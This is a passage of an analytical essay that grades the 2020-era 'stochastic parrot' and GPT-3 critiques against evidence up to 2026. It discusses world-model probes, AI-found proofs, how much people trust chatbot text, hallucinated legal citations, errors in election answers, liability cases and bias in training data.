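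Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer who had early access to GPT-3, objected to this method of testing. He argued that a good answer proves the model has some knowledge, but a bad one doesn't prove the knowledge is missing, because the prompt or the settings may be at fault. His example was a test of word meanings on which OpenAI had measured GPT-3 at below chance, but better prompts raised it above 70%. He still agreed with Marcus and Davis that GPT-3 was weak at common sense, writing that it struggled with the kind people find effortless after childhood.

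Marcus and Davis had expected the objection. They reported that GPT-3 gave the right answer about the grape juice when they introduced the story with an explanation and offered two options, "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture". Their reply was that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. As a complaint about relying on GPT-3 for advice, this is convincing, and Gwern's principle doesn't touch it. It is weaker as support for their statement that GPT-3 learns only correlations between words, because a model that gets the answer right under some wordings has to be getting it from somewhere. (With two options to choose from, though, a single right answer could also be luck.)

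Rerunning the prompts on newer models is a flawed test because the prompts are now public. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives an example. When asked to explain an accidental correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, GPT-3 had once come up with stories about the North Korean economy and the price of krill. By March 2022 it gave the same sensible answer every time: "There is no known reason for this correlation." The title raises the suspicion that OpenAI had corrected particular answers by hand. A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had switched its customers in January 2022 to versions of GPT-3 trained further on human ratings, so the newer answers came from a different model under the same name. Either way, a correct answer to a famous prompt is weak evidence of understanding. The stacking problem that the Microsoft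 researchers gave GPT-4 is better evidence because they made it up themselves, and it requires the same physical common sense as the table in the doorway.

Marcus and Davis asked researchers not to use their list to measure progress. Their lasting claim is the general one that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". Developers have since added much besides data, so the improvement from GPT-3 to the models of 2026 cannot show what more data alone would have done.

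### "Any model of the world"

The Parrots paper goes further than Bender and Koller by claiming that the text a language model produces does not rest on "any model of the world". It also claims that the text does not rest on an intention to communicate or on a picture of what the reader is thinking. The claim about intent follows if one accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which is based on intents. But researchers can investigate whether a network contains a model of the world by looking inside it.

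The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who is sympathetic to the paper, went through this passage line by line in October. He accepts that a language model has a model of something, but he thinks it is a model of how people talk about the world, not of the world itself. In his view, a chatbot gains little meaning by looking up a train timetable, because the timetable reaches it as more text. He finds the claim about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, since developers now train models on human ratings so that their answers suit an imagined reader. He also notes that much of the training data consists of people sharing their thoughts with others, which the paper states it never included. He thinks a model learns the outward form of these exchanges without sharing thoughts itself.

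In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe one of the experiments that bear directly on the claim about a model of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on records of Othello games, written as lists of moves such as F5, D6, C3. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, but it learned to continue the games with legal moves. It could not have memorised every possible game, because there are far too many. To find out how it did this, Li and colleagues trained a small second program, called a probe, to guess from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe's error rate was 1.7%.

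That alone might mean only that the network's activity contains a record of the moves and that the probe had learned to work out the board from that record. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activity to match a board with a different disc on one square. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This showed that it had been predicting moves using an internal board, which it had built only from strings of moves.

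Othello is a very favourable case, because a list of moves completely determines the position, while a newspaper article leaves out almost everything about the situation it describes. The result still shows that training on string prediction can produce an internal model of what the strings are about, a possibility the Parrots paper's wording rules out. It doesn't show how detailed or accurate the models inside ChatGPT are. Goldstein and Levinstein compare work of this kind with five philosophical accounts of what it takes for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, affects behaviour, supports sensible reasoning, has a structure that mirrors the thing's, or arose through some process of selection. They think LLMs satisfy all five. They find the evidence that LLMs also have beliefs and desires suggestive but inconclusive.

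Gyges also relies on a result by Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images represent things in increasingly similar ways as they get larger. They measured how closely the two kinds of network match in which items they represent as alike. The rise in this score is hard to explain if a text model learns only surface patterns. The score was still low, about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a complete match, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counted as strong.

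None of these experiments bears on meaning as Bender and Koller define it, which is the relation between language and communicative intent. A network that tracks an Othello board has a model of the board but shows no evidence of such intent.

### The proofs of 2026

In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems are false. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has certified it. Scott Aaronson,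 one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

These results are overwhelming evidence about behaviour. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Nobody had written these proofs down before, so the models can't have copied them. One could stretch "stitching together" to cover any new arrangement of familiar symbols, but then it would describe mathematicians' work equally well.

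Bender and Koller's supporters can answer that formal proof is as close to pure form as any subject. A formal proof is a string of symbols that follows certain rules, and a program with no understanding of mathematics can check it. Bender and colleagues had already conceded that language models succeed at tasks they can approach by manipulating form. But Bender and Koller had treated even simple addition as lying outside language. The systems that found the proofs had also trained on much more than text prediction, and a proof checker's verdicts tie a string to something that is true or false independently of it, much as unit tests do for Java. By Bender and Koller's own exception, such systems may have learned some meaning.

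### Bender's and Mitchell's clarifications

Bender and Mitchell both returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026. In May, Bender wrote that it describes what language models are, and that later results therefore could not disprove it. Mitchell argued in a post that AI is not a stochastic parrot, applying the phrase only to language models and not to AI systems that combine them with other components. She explained that a language model uses what it has learned about sequences to produce short, probable continuations, and is not built to repeat text word for word. She also defended the phrase as a protection against treating machines as people, since fluent text leads readers to assume a human-like process behind it.

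Mitchell's distinction is fair to the original text, which defined its subject as systems trained on string prediction. Several critics make the same distinction to argue for retiring the phrase "stochastic parrot". The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) says the phrase described next-word predictors when further training was just beginning. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), the philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie say they think it suited the early models but not reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, test them and correct themselves. These models gain information from their own output, which parrots don't. Kempt and Lavie still consider this reasoning brittle because it lacks grounding and common sense. They also worry that people who picture a parrot will underestimate the technology's risks.

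The boundary between the language model and the other components is less clear. Web search and a code runner are separate programs that a developer can switch off. But the psychologist Zhicheng Lin explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that post-training changes the same parameters that hold what the model learned from text, and leaves no neutral core underneath. A 2026 chatbot without its tools is therefore still not the system that the Parrots paper defined.

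Another psychologist, Gary Lupyan (2025), describes preliminary tests in *Large language models have learned to use language* that make the boundary look even less important. Models trained only to predict text could write implausible sentences, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but had trouble writing sentences that were grammatical and truly meaningless. They gained this ability after a little more training on a small set of instructions and answers, which included no examples of judging grammar. The models seem to have learned most of what they needed from text prediction, and post-training seems to have made that knowledge usable. In an informal experiment, GPT-5 was as good as people at composing meaningless sentences, which requires keeping grammar and sense apart. Lupyan also cites a 2025 study in which LLMs passed the Turing test, a harder version of O's deception because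 the judges know that they may be talking to a machine. He judges language users by how competently they use language, and he calls the parrot label an insult to the intelligence of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT every week.

Bender's reply, by contrast, implies that no result can disprove the phrase. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't count against it, but a chatbot's blunders don't support it either. Gyges, arguing against Bender, reaches nearly the same view. He calls the argument circular because Bender and Koller define meaning as involving something outside language, observe that the training data are language, and conclude that the model cannot learn meaning. The conclusion is valid, but it reflects how they define meaning.

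Many linguists instead hold that the way people use a word makes up at least part of its meaning. Text contains those patterns of use. Much language is also about other language, as when a lawyer interprets a statute, and most people learn what habeas corpus is by reading or hearing about it. Bender and Koller's definition does capture something readers care about, which is that when a person makes a statement, somebody meant it and can answer for it. Salvaggio's gloss on the phrase, fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability behind it, keeps that point without the claim about models of the world.

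### The garden path

In the Parrots paper, Bender and colleagues also asked whether a model that can "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding" teaches anyone how to build machines that understand, or whether the field had "been led down the garden path". They worried that researchers were spending their time on ever larger models and more benchmark scores when they could have been trying other approaches.

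In 2021 there was good evidence for the first part of this claim. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found in 2019 that BERT scored 77% on a test of understanding arguments, three points below untrained people. BERT had picked up on accidental cues, such as the presence of the word "not" in one of the possible answers. When Niven and Kao altered the test so these cues no longer helped, BERT's performance fell to chance.

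The worry was a poor forecast of where the research would lead. Developers who kept enlarging language models got systems that write software and prove theorems, and later techniques, such as training on checked answers, built on large language models rather than replacing them. At most, the forecast was right that text prediction was not enough by itself. Developers did turn to images, human ratings and automatic tests, which roughly fits Bender and Koller's exception. The other half of the worry, about lost opportunities, is impossible to check because nobody knows what the same money and talent would have achieved elsewhere.

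### Grades

| Statement | Specificity (0–4) | Falsifiable by December 2026 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | | | |
| No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | 3 | Yes | Not borne out |
| A system that knows only text cannot help with the catapult or the bear | 2 | Partly | Not borne out for LLMs |
| Models trained on code without outputs, or on unconnected text and photographs, cannot answer questions about outputs or photographs | 3 | Yes | Undecidable |
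| More data does not make for trustworthy intelligence (Marcus and Davis) | 1 | Partly | Undecidable |
| **General thesis** | | | |
| A system trained only on form cannot learn meaning | 2 | No | Undecidable |
| A language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world | 2 | Partly | Not borne out |
| Work on large language models may be a garden path | 1 | Partly | Not borne out on capability; undecidable on lost opportunities |

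The table omits Marcus and Davis's reports of individual failures because they accurately describe GPT-3 in August 2020. The claim about the sum scores 3 for specificity because it names the task and the systems, and "any" covers every later model. It is the most definite statement the critics of 2020 made about understanding, and the most plainly wrong.

The grade for "any model of the world" is based on reading the phrase as an internal representation that shapes the output. A reader who takes it to mean contact with the actual state of the world, as Salvaggio does, would mark the claim undecidable. The claim about form and meaning would keep its grade whatever LLMs did, because Bender and Koller's definition makes it true of any pure language model, which hardly anyone uses in 2026.

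## Whether fluent text misleads people

The harm a language model's text does depends on how readers treat it, whatever goes on inside the model. Readers normally form a rough idea of who wrote a sentence and what the writer wanted, and assume that someone takes responsibility for it. Bender and colleagues argued that people read machine text the same way, even though in their view it has no writer, and so will trust statements that nobody is responsible for.

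### The argument in the Parrots paper

The argument starts from conversation, in which two people have intentions, know that they share some common ground, and keep track of what the other is thinking. People use the same abilities to write for strangers or to read a book by someone they have never met. If a language model has no intentions, then what its reader seems to understand is "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". The danger comes from readers assuming that the words express the intent of people "who have accountability for what is said".

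Bender and colleagues illustrate this with the answer GPT-3 gave when McGuffie and Newhouse asked who led the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company. The answer was a full biography of Dmitry Utkin, with a year of birth, a seat in the Russian parliament and a series of military commands. Bender and colleagues use it to show that the text stays on topic and seems coherent, but they do not say whether the biography is true.

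The paper barely discusses accuracy in general, and its sections on harms and remedies give no error rate for any text generator or estimate of how error rates might change. Its closest discussion is about machine translation, where Bender and colleagues warn that translations are often fluent but wrong, and that readers who don't know the original language cannot tell. They also imagine users who ask a model for something like tax avoidance advice, knowing that the answer is "synthetic and therefore not credible". By contrast, in a 2026 poll described by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check facts.

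The argument makes three predictions: people will attribute a mind to the system, they will rely on its answers more than they should, and it will be unclear who is responsible for its errors. The second is "automation bias", the paper's term for accepting a machine's output without the checks one would otherwise make. The predictions need separate grades because any of them could come true without the others. For example, a lawyer can trust a chatbot's citations without believing it has a mind, and a judge may still know who is responsible for any errors.

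### Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told The Washington Post. Google had dismissed his claim and put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, and it later fired him.

Days after the story of Lemoine's claim appeared, Gebru and Mitchell (2022) wrote in *We Warned Google* that this was "exactly what we had warned would happen back in 2020". That is only roughly right. Their earlier paper's section on harms does not discuss machine sentience, and its conclusion warns about readers who mistake a model's output for the words of an accountable person or organisation. Lemoine knew that a program had produced the text and concluded that the program was a person, which is a different mistake, if it was one.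 His claim does fit the paper's broader point that people see a mind behind fluent language.

One engineer's belief is also weak evidence, because so many people use chatbots that someone was bound to form it. The tendency was already well known. Bender and colleagues cite Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1960s program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules, and people still confided in it. Almost anyone who knew about ELIZA would have expected a case like Lemoine's.

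Another explanation for such beliefs is that companies encourage them. Fortune (2022) reported an argument on Twitter between Bender and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, who did not think OpenAI's own statements were to blame for Lemoine's belief. Bender replied sarcastically that OpenAI claimed to be making progress towards general AI by building bigger language models, yet apparently thought it had no influence on people who find chatbots sentient. Gebru and Mitchell made the same complaint about Google, pointing out that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the vice president who had dismissed Lemoine's claim, had just described LaMDA in the Economist as an "artificial cerebral cortex". If the critics are right, fluency is only part of the cause.

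### How many people see a mind

Surveys suggest that most people doubt chatbots have experiences, although few rule it out. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults, chosen to represent the population, and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which to perceive things and to feel, for example, pleasure or pain. The public's median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had it was 5%. The mean was 16%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The researchers' median was 1% and their mean was 12%.

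How many people seem misled depends heavily on how the question is asked. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two thirds of 300 Americans attributed at least some capacity for experience to ChatGPT. They counted everyone who chose a point above the lowest on the scale, so someone who thought experience very unlikely would have been included.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked which jobs an AI could do at human level without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think this of any ability on the list. If people infer subjective experience from competence, more of them should come to believe that chatbots are conscious as chatbots take on more of this work.

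How readily people see a mind in a chatbot also varies by product. *Digital Companionship* (2025) surveyed people who used either ChatGPT or Replika, a companion app. Replika's users gave it a mean sentience score of 5.43, while ChatGPT's users gave theirs 2.14. Personhood scores were closer, at 3.53 and 2.30. Replika does not write more fluently than ChatGPT, so fluency can't explain the difference. Either the design of a companion app encourages users to see a mind in it, or people who already tend to see one choose such apps. The survey can't separate these explanations because its participants had chosen which product to use.

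Emotional use of chatbots seems to be much more common than belief in their sentience. The polling firm YouGov screened about 4,000 American internet users for *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) and found that 27% used AI for emotional or social purposes. The share was 36% among people under 30, 14% among those over 65, and 66% among daily chatbot users. But a person can find comfort in writing to a chatbot, as in writing a diary, without believing it is sentient.

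Knowing a lot about minds does not prevent the belief either. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in an op-ed that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious, according to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026). It is harder to say whether he was misled than the Parrots paper's wording implies. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reports that experts either agree that current chatbots are not conscious or regard the evidence as inconclusive. It adds that nobody has systematically studied what state of mind people are expressing when they attribute consciousness to chatbots. Somebody who says that ChatGPT "feels bad" about a mistake may firmly believe it, be guessing, or be talking loosely.

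All these surveys measure whether people think chatbots have experiences or are sentient. Bender and colleagues wrote about a weaker assumption, that a text has an intention behind it. Probably far more people make that assumption, at least while they are reading, than believe chatbots are conscious, and surveys about consciousness won't count them.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings give the best count of excessive reliance on chatbots, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists and a judge has usually written down what happened. The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca*. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. He did not think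 a person was writing the answers, but he assumed they came from real records.

The programmer Simon Willison thought at the time that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the mistake. In a later blog post, Willison (2025), he called that view naive. The post was about a database that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began in April 2025. When Willison wrote, it listed 116 cases from 12 countries. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 by the end of December, about 90% of them decided in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

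Charlotin writes that his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions for cases where someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. Most entries concern fake citations. The database leaves out invented material that neither the court nor the other side noticed, and anything a judge dealt with in passing.

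The number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. He mostly credits better models and tools. The decline may turn out smaller than it looks, because some cases come to light late. The database now holds 944 cases from before 2026, about 230 more than it held when 2025 ended. Late discoveries will probably add to the recent quarters too.

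Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI. The number of such filings is surely growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while the number of cases fell, the risk per AI-drafted filing has dropped. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

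Most of the people caught were representing themselves, which weakens the comparison with careful legal work. Many could not have paid a lawyer, so their choice was between a chatbot and no help. Charlotin has noted that some lawyers who cite fake cases still win because they were right on the merits, according to Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*. Judge Linda Kevins of New York wrote in a January ruling that such blunders waste the court's time and the opposing party's money, and may harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions.

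The professional cases are the best evidence for automation bias, since these people had the training and the duty to check. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses. A post on the Irish blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, so the prosecutor may not have set out to consult a chatbot. Lee (2026), a British barrister, keeps a count of suspected and confirmed cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which reached 100 in October.

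Specialist products reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools that look up documents before answering gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Hicks also points to mistakes that a database of fake citations will rarely catch, such as arguments that cite real cases but subtly hurt the client.

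### Wrong answers about news and voting

Ordinary users ask chatbots about current events far more often than about case law. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

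Several groups ran similar tests before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to seven AI products. They had collected 151,872 answers by late October. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

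Across all question types, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error, and Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. When asked about voting in Spanish, the products refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Harder tasks produced more errors. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every county in the United States. In 48% of cases, the chatbots did not say which congressional district the address was in, and ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Many of the errors came from websites the chatbots cited, some of which seemed to be written by AI. Repeating a false source is a different failure from the one Bender and colleagues described, in which the text has no source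 behind it.

These studies measure how often chatbots are wrong, but not how many people believed the answers, and excessive reliance requires both. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, but nobody has counted the voters who missed a deadline because of a chatbot's answer.

Users' own reports provide a little evidence. In May 2026, 39% of American LLM users said they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Most also reported benefits, such as learning new things or getting better advice than friends or family might have given. People who worry about depending on a tool may check its answers more often than people who don't.

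### Trials with professionals

Controlled trials come closest to testing automation bias, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran one in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who were already trained in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The physicians who got sound advice were about 85% accurate and those who got the flawed advice about 73%, so their training did not prevent flawed advice from lowering accuracy.

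People can also rely on a model too little. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians difficult diagnostic cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. The two groups scored almost the same, 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The physicians would have done better by deferring to it more, a possibility the Parrots paper does not consider.

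In an experiment with 758 management consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 helped one group and misled another. On a set of 18 ordinary consulting tasks, such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 finished about 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. The researchers gave about half of the consultants a different task, a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. On that problem, 84% of those without AI found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

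### Text that is usually right

These results support the objection that a chatbot's text can be true even if no one meant it. A voter who gets the correct opening hours for a polling station from a chatbot and turns up on time has not been misled about the hours. The paper's argument about communicative intent shows at most that readers are wrong to picture a writer behind the text. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the models are persuasive because they supply facts or factual claims and are "just good clear explainers". Before a school board election, he uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked an AI which candidate suited him best. He could have checked the answer against the video.

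The strength of this objection depends on error rates, and the evidence on whether they are falling is mixed. In January 2024 a panel of about 50 election officials, journalists and other experts judged that half of the answers five models gave to voters' questions were inaccurate, according to two of the organisers in the Las Vegas Sun. The nonprofit's figure of 13.9% for October 2026 is much lower, but it came from different models, questions and graders. Only five months earlier, the company Forum AI had found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

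The company NewsGuard tests the ten leading chatbots with prompts about false stories that are already circulating. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Much of the rise came from a drop in refusals, from 31% to none over the same year, which also raised the share of replies that corrected the false story.

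Part of the critics' point holds even if the error rate is low. Misspellings and gaps help a reader spot a careless letter, but an LLM's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. GPT-4 did badly on the task given to Dell'Acqua's second group of consultants, and nothing in its text showed this. A chatbot's average accuracy helps a user decide how much to trust it overall, but not which answers to check.

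People seem to have absorbed some of these warnings, and chatbots have evidently become widely used without being widely trusted. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 49% used chatbots and 40% expected AI to harm society.

### Who answers for the text

Bender and colleagues tied their worry about trust to accountability, writing that synthetic text can enter conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it". In a footnote, they proposed a test to distinguish real communicative intent from merely steering text towards a topic or style. They would ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

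Whoever signs a court filing is responsible for it, and courts have not accepted a chatbot as an excuse. There is still some room for argument about responsibility within a legal team. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. Courts have also begun to write the duty into their rules. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 court rule that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited".

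A company's chatbot raises a different question, since no person signs its answers. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused his claim and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument. It described the airline as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

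Gebru and Mitchell warned in 2022 that calling a product sentient implies that an independent being, rather than the company that made it, is responsible for any wrongdoing. Air Canada's defence came close to that argument without claiming the chatbot was sentient, and it failed. The case is weaker evidence about LLMs than its fame suggests, because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt also used the chatbot some weeks before ChatGPT came out, so it was probably an older program with scripted answers.

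A lawsuit against the maker of a general-purpose chatbot had a different result. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. The court reasoned in part that a reasonable reader would not have taken the statement as fact, because ChatGPT warned users about mistakes, and that the journalist had not believed it.

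Together the decisions suggest that whoever presents generated text as their own is responsible for it, whether a lawyer, a prosecutor or an airline. When a person asks a general chatbot a question directly, the developer's warning shifts much of the risk to that person. The same would apply to a voter who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer. Bender and colleagues described this gap in responsibility, and it applies to the most common way people now use LLMs.

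But the Air Canada decision complicates their argument. Moffatt treated the chatbot's words as those of an organisation accountable for them. He was right by the test in their footnote, because the tribunal held the airline responsible. Accountability depends on law and contracts, which can change without any change in the model.

### Grades

| Prediction | Specificity (0–4) | Falsifiable by December 2026 | Accuracy |
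|---|---|---|---|
| People will attribute a mind to systems that write fluently | 2 | Partly | Partly borne out |
| People will rely on generated text more than they should | 2 | Partly | Borne out |
| Nobody will be accountable for generated text | 1 | Partly | Partly borne out |

The predictions about minds and reliance each get 2 points because they name the effect and the people it would happen to. The prediction about accountability gets 1 because Bender and colleagues did not say whose text or which harms no one would be accountable for. All three are partly falsifiable. They use words such as "can" and "potential", so almost no single result could have refuted them, but consistent findings that users ignored bad advice, or that courts always found someone liable, would have counted against them.

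The claim that people attribute a mind to language models gets a grade of "partly" because the surveys measure belief that the models have experiences, which most people think is unlikely. The grade would be "borne out" if the claim were only that people assume an intention behind the words.

The "borne out" rating for reliance rests mainly on the trial with planted errors and on the professionals who filed invented cases. It applies to people's reliance on AI, but not to the paper's explanation for that reliance. In the trials, researchers varied whether the advice was right or whether people had AI at all, but never how fluently the AI wrote, so clumsily worded advice from a computer might have misled the physicians just as often.

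## Whether models amplify bias

Readers who accept a chatbot's facts without checking them may accept its assumptions too. Bender and colleagues expected those assumptions to favour people who already have power. They argued that web text over-represents dominant views, that developers' filters remove minority voices, and that language models "will reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input".

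### From web users to word lists

Bender and colleagues traced the distortion through each stage of building a dataset. It starts with internet users, who are younger than the general population and more likely to live in rich countries. Developers then draw heavily on particular sites. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links posted on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that 8.8% to 15% were women or girls.

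Harassment drives some people off the large sites, and moderators can make this worse. The paper cites research on Twitter users who received death threats and then lost their accounts, while the people threatening them kept theirs. Those who leave may start their own blogs, as older people have done to discuss age discrimination. But web crawlers find pages by following links, so they are likely to miss a blog that few sites link to.

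Developers then discard much of what they collect. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep the pages that most resembled GPT-2's training text. For C4, the collection used for T5 and Switch-C, Google removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues expected this list to remove pages by and for LGBTQ people, because it includes words such as "twink", gay slang for a slim young man. Models would then see less text that describes LGBTQ people favourably.

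Jesse Dodge and colleagues checked this in 2021 by rebuilding C4, recovering the pages that the word list had removed, and using a classifier to estimate each page's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic writers, but only about 6% of those in English associated with white writers. It had also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. The dialect figures are rough because the classifier was trained on tweets, but the gap is far too wide to be a classification error. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) estimates that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

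### Reproduction and amplification

A model reproduces a bias if its output is as skewed as its training data, and amplifies it if the output is more skewed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured both sides. They studied a system that looks at a photograph and labels the activity, the person doing it and the objects involved. For each activity, they calculated the share of the people doing it who were women:

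b = c(activity, woman) / [c(activity, woman) + c(activity, man)]

Here c is the number of images with that combination of labels. In the training images of cooking, b was 0.66, and when the trained system labelled new images of cooking, b was 0.84. A system that only reproduced the skew would have labelled about two thirds of the cooks as women, so the amplification was 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18. Across all the activities, the average amplification was 0.05, and 46% of the activities showed some amplification.

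Amplification happens because the system gives its single best guess. If a photograph leaves the cook's sex unclear, "woman" will be right about two times out of three, so the system makes the fewest errors by answering "woman" every time. Zhao and colleagues also reduced amplification by 40.5% on this task, with almost no loss of accuracy, by requiring the system's labels, taken together, to stay close to the proportions in the training data.

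This was an image-labelling system, and its results don't automatically apply to language models. Suppose a language model gives a cook a 66% probability of being a woman, matching the proportion in its training text. If a program draws each word in proportion to the model's probabilities, about 66% of the cooks in its stories will be women. If it always takes the most probable word, every cook will be a woman. The same model can therefore reproduce a bias at one setting and amplify it at another. Post-training can also shift the probabilities in either direction.

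### The evidence in 2020 and 2021

Bender and colleagues cite *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) to support the word "amplify". The researchers took 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and had five models continue each one 25 times. An automatic scorer called Perspective API then estimated how likely a reader was to find each continuation rude or disrespectful. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation in its 25 attempts for about half of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones.

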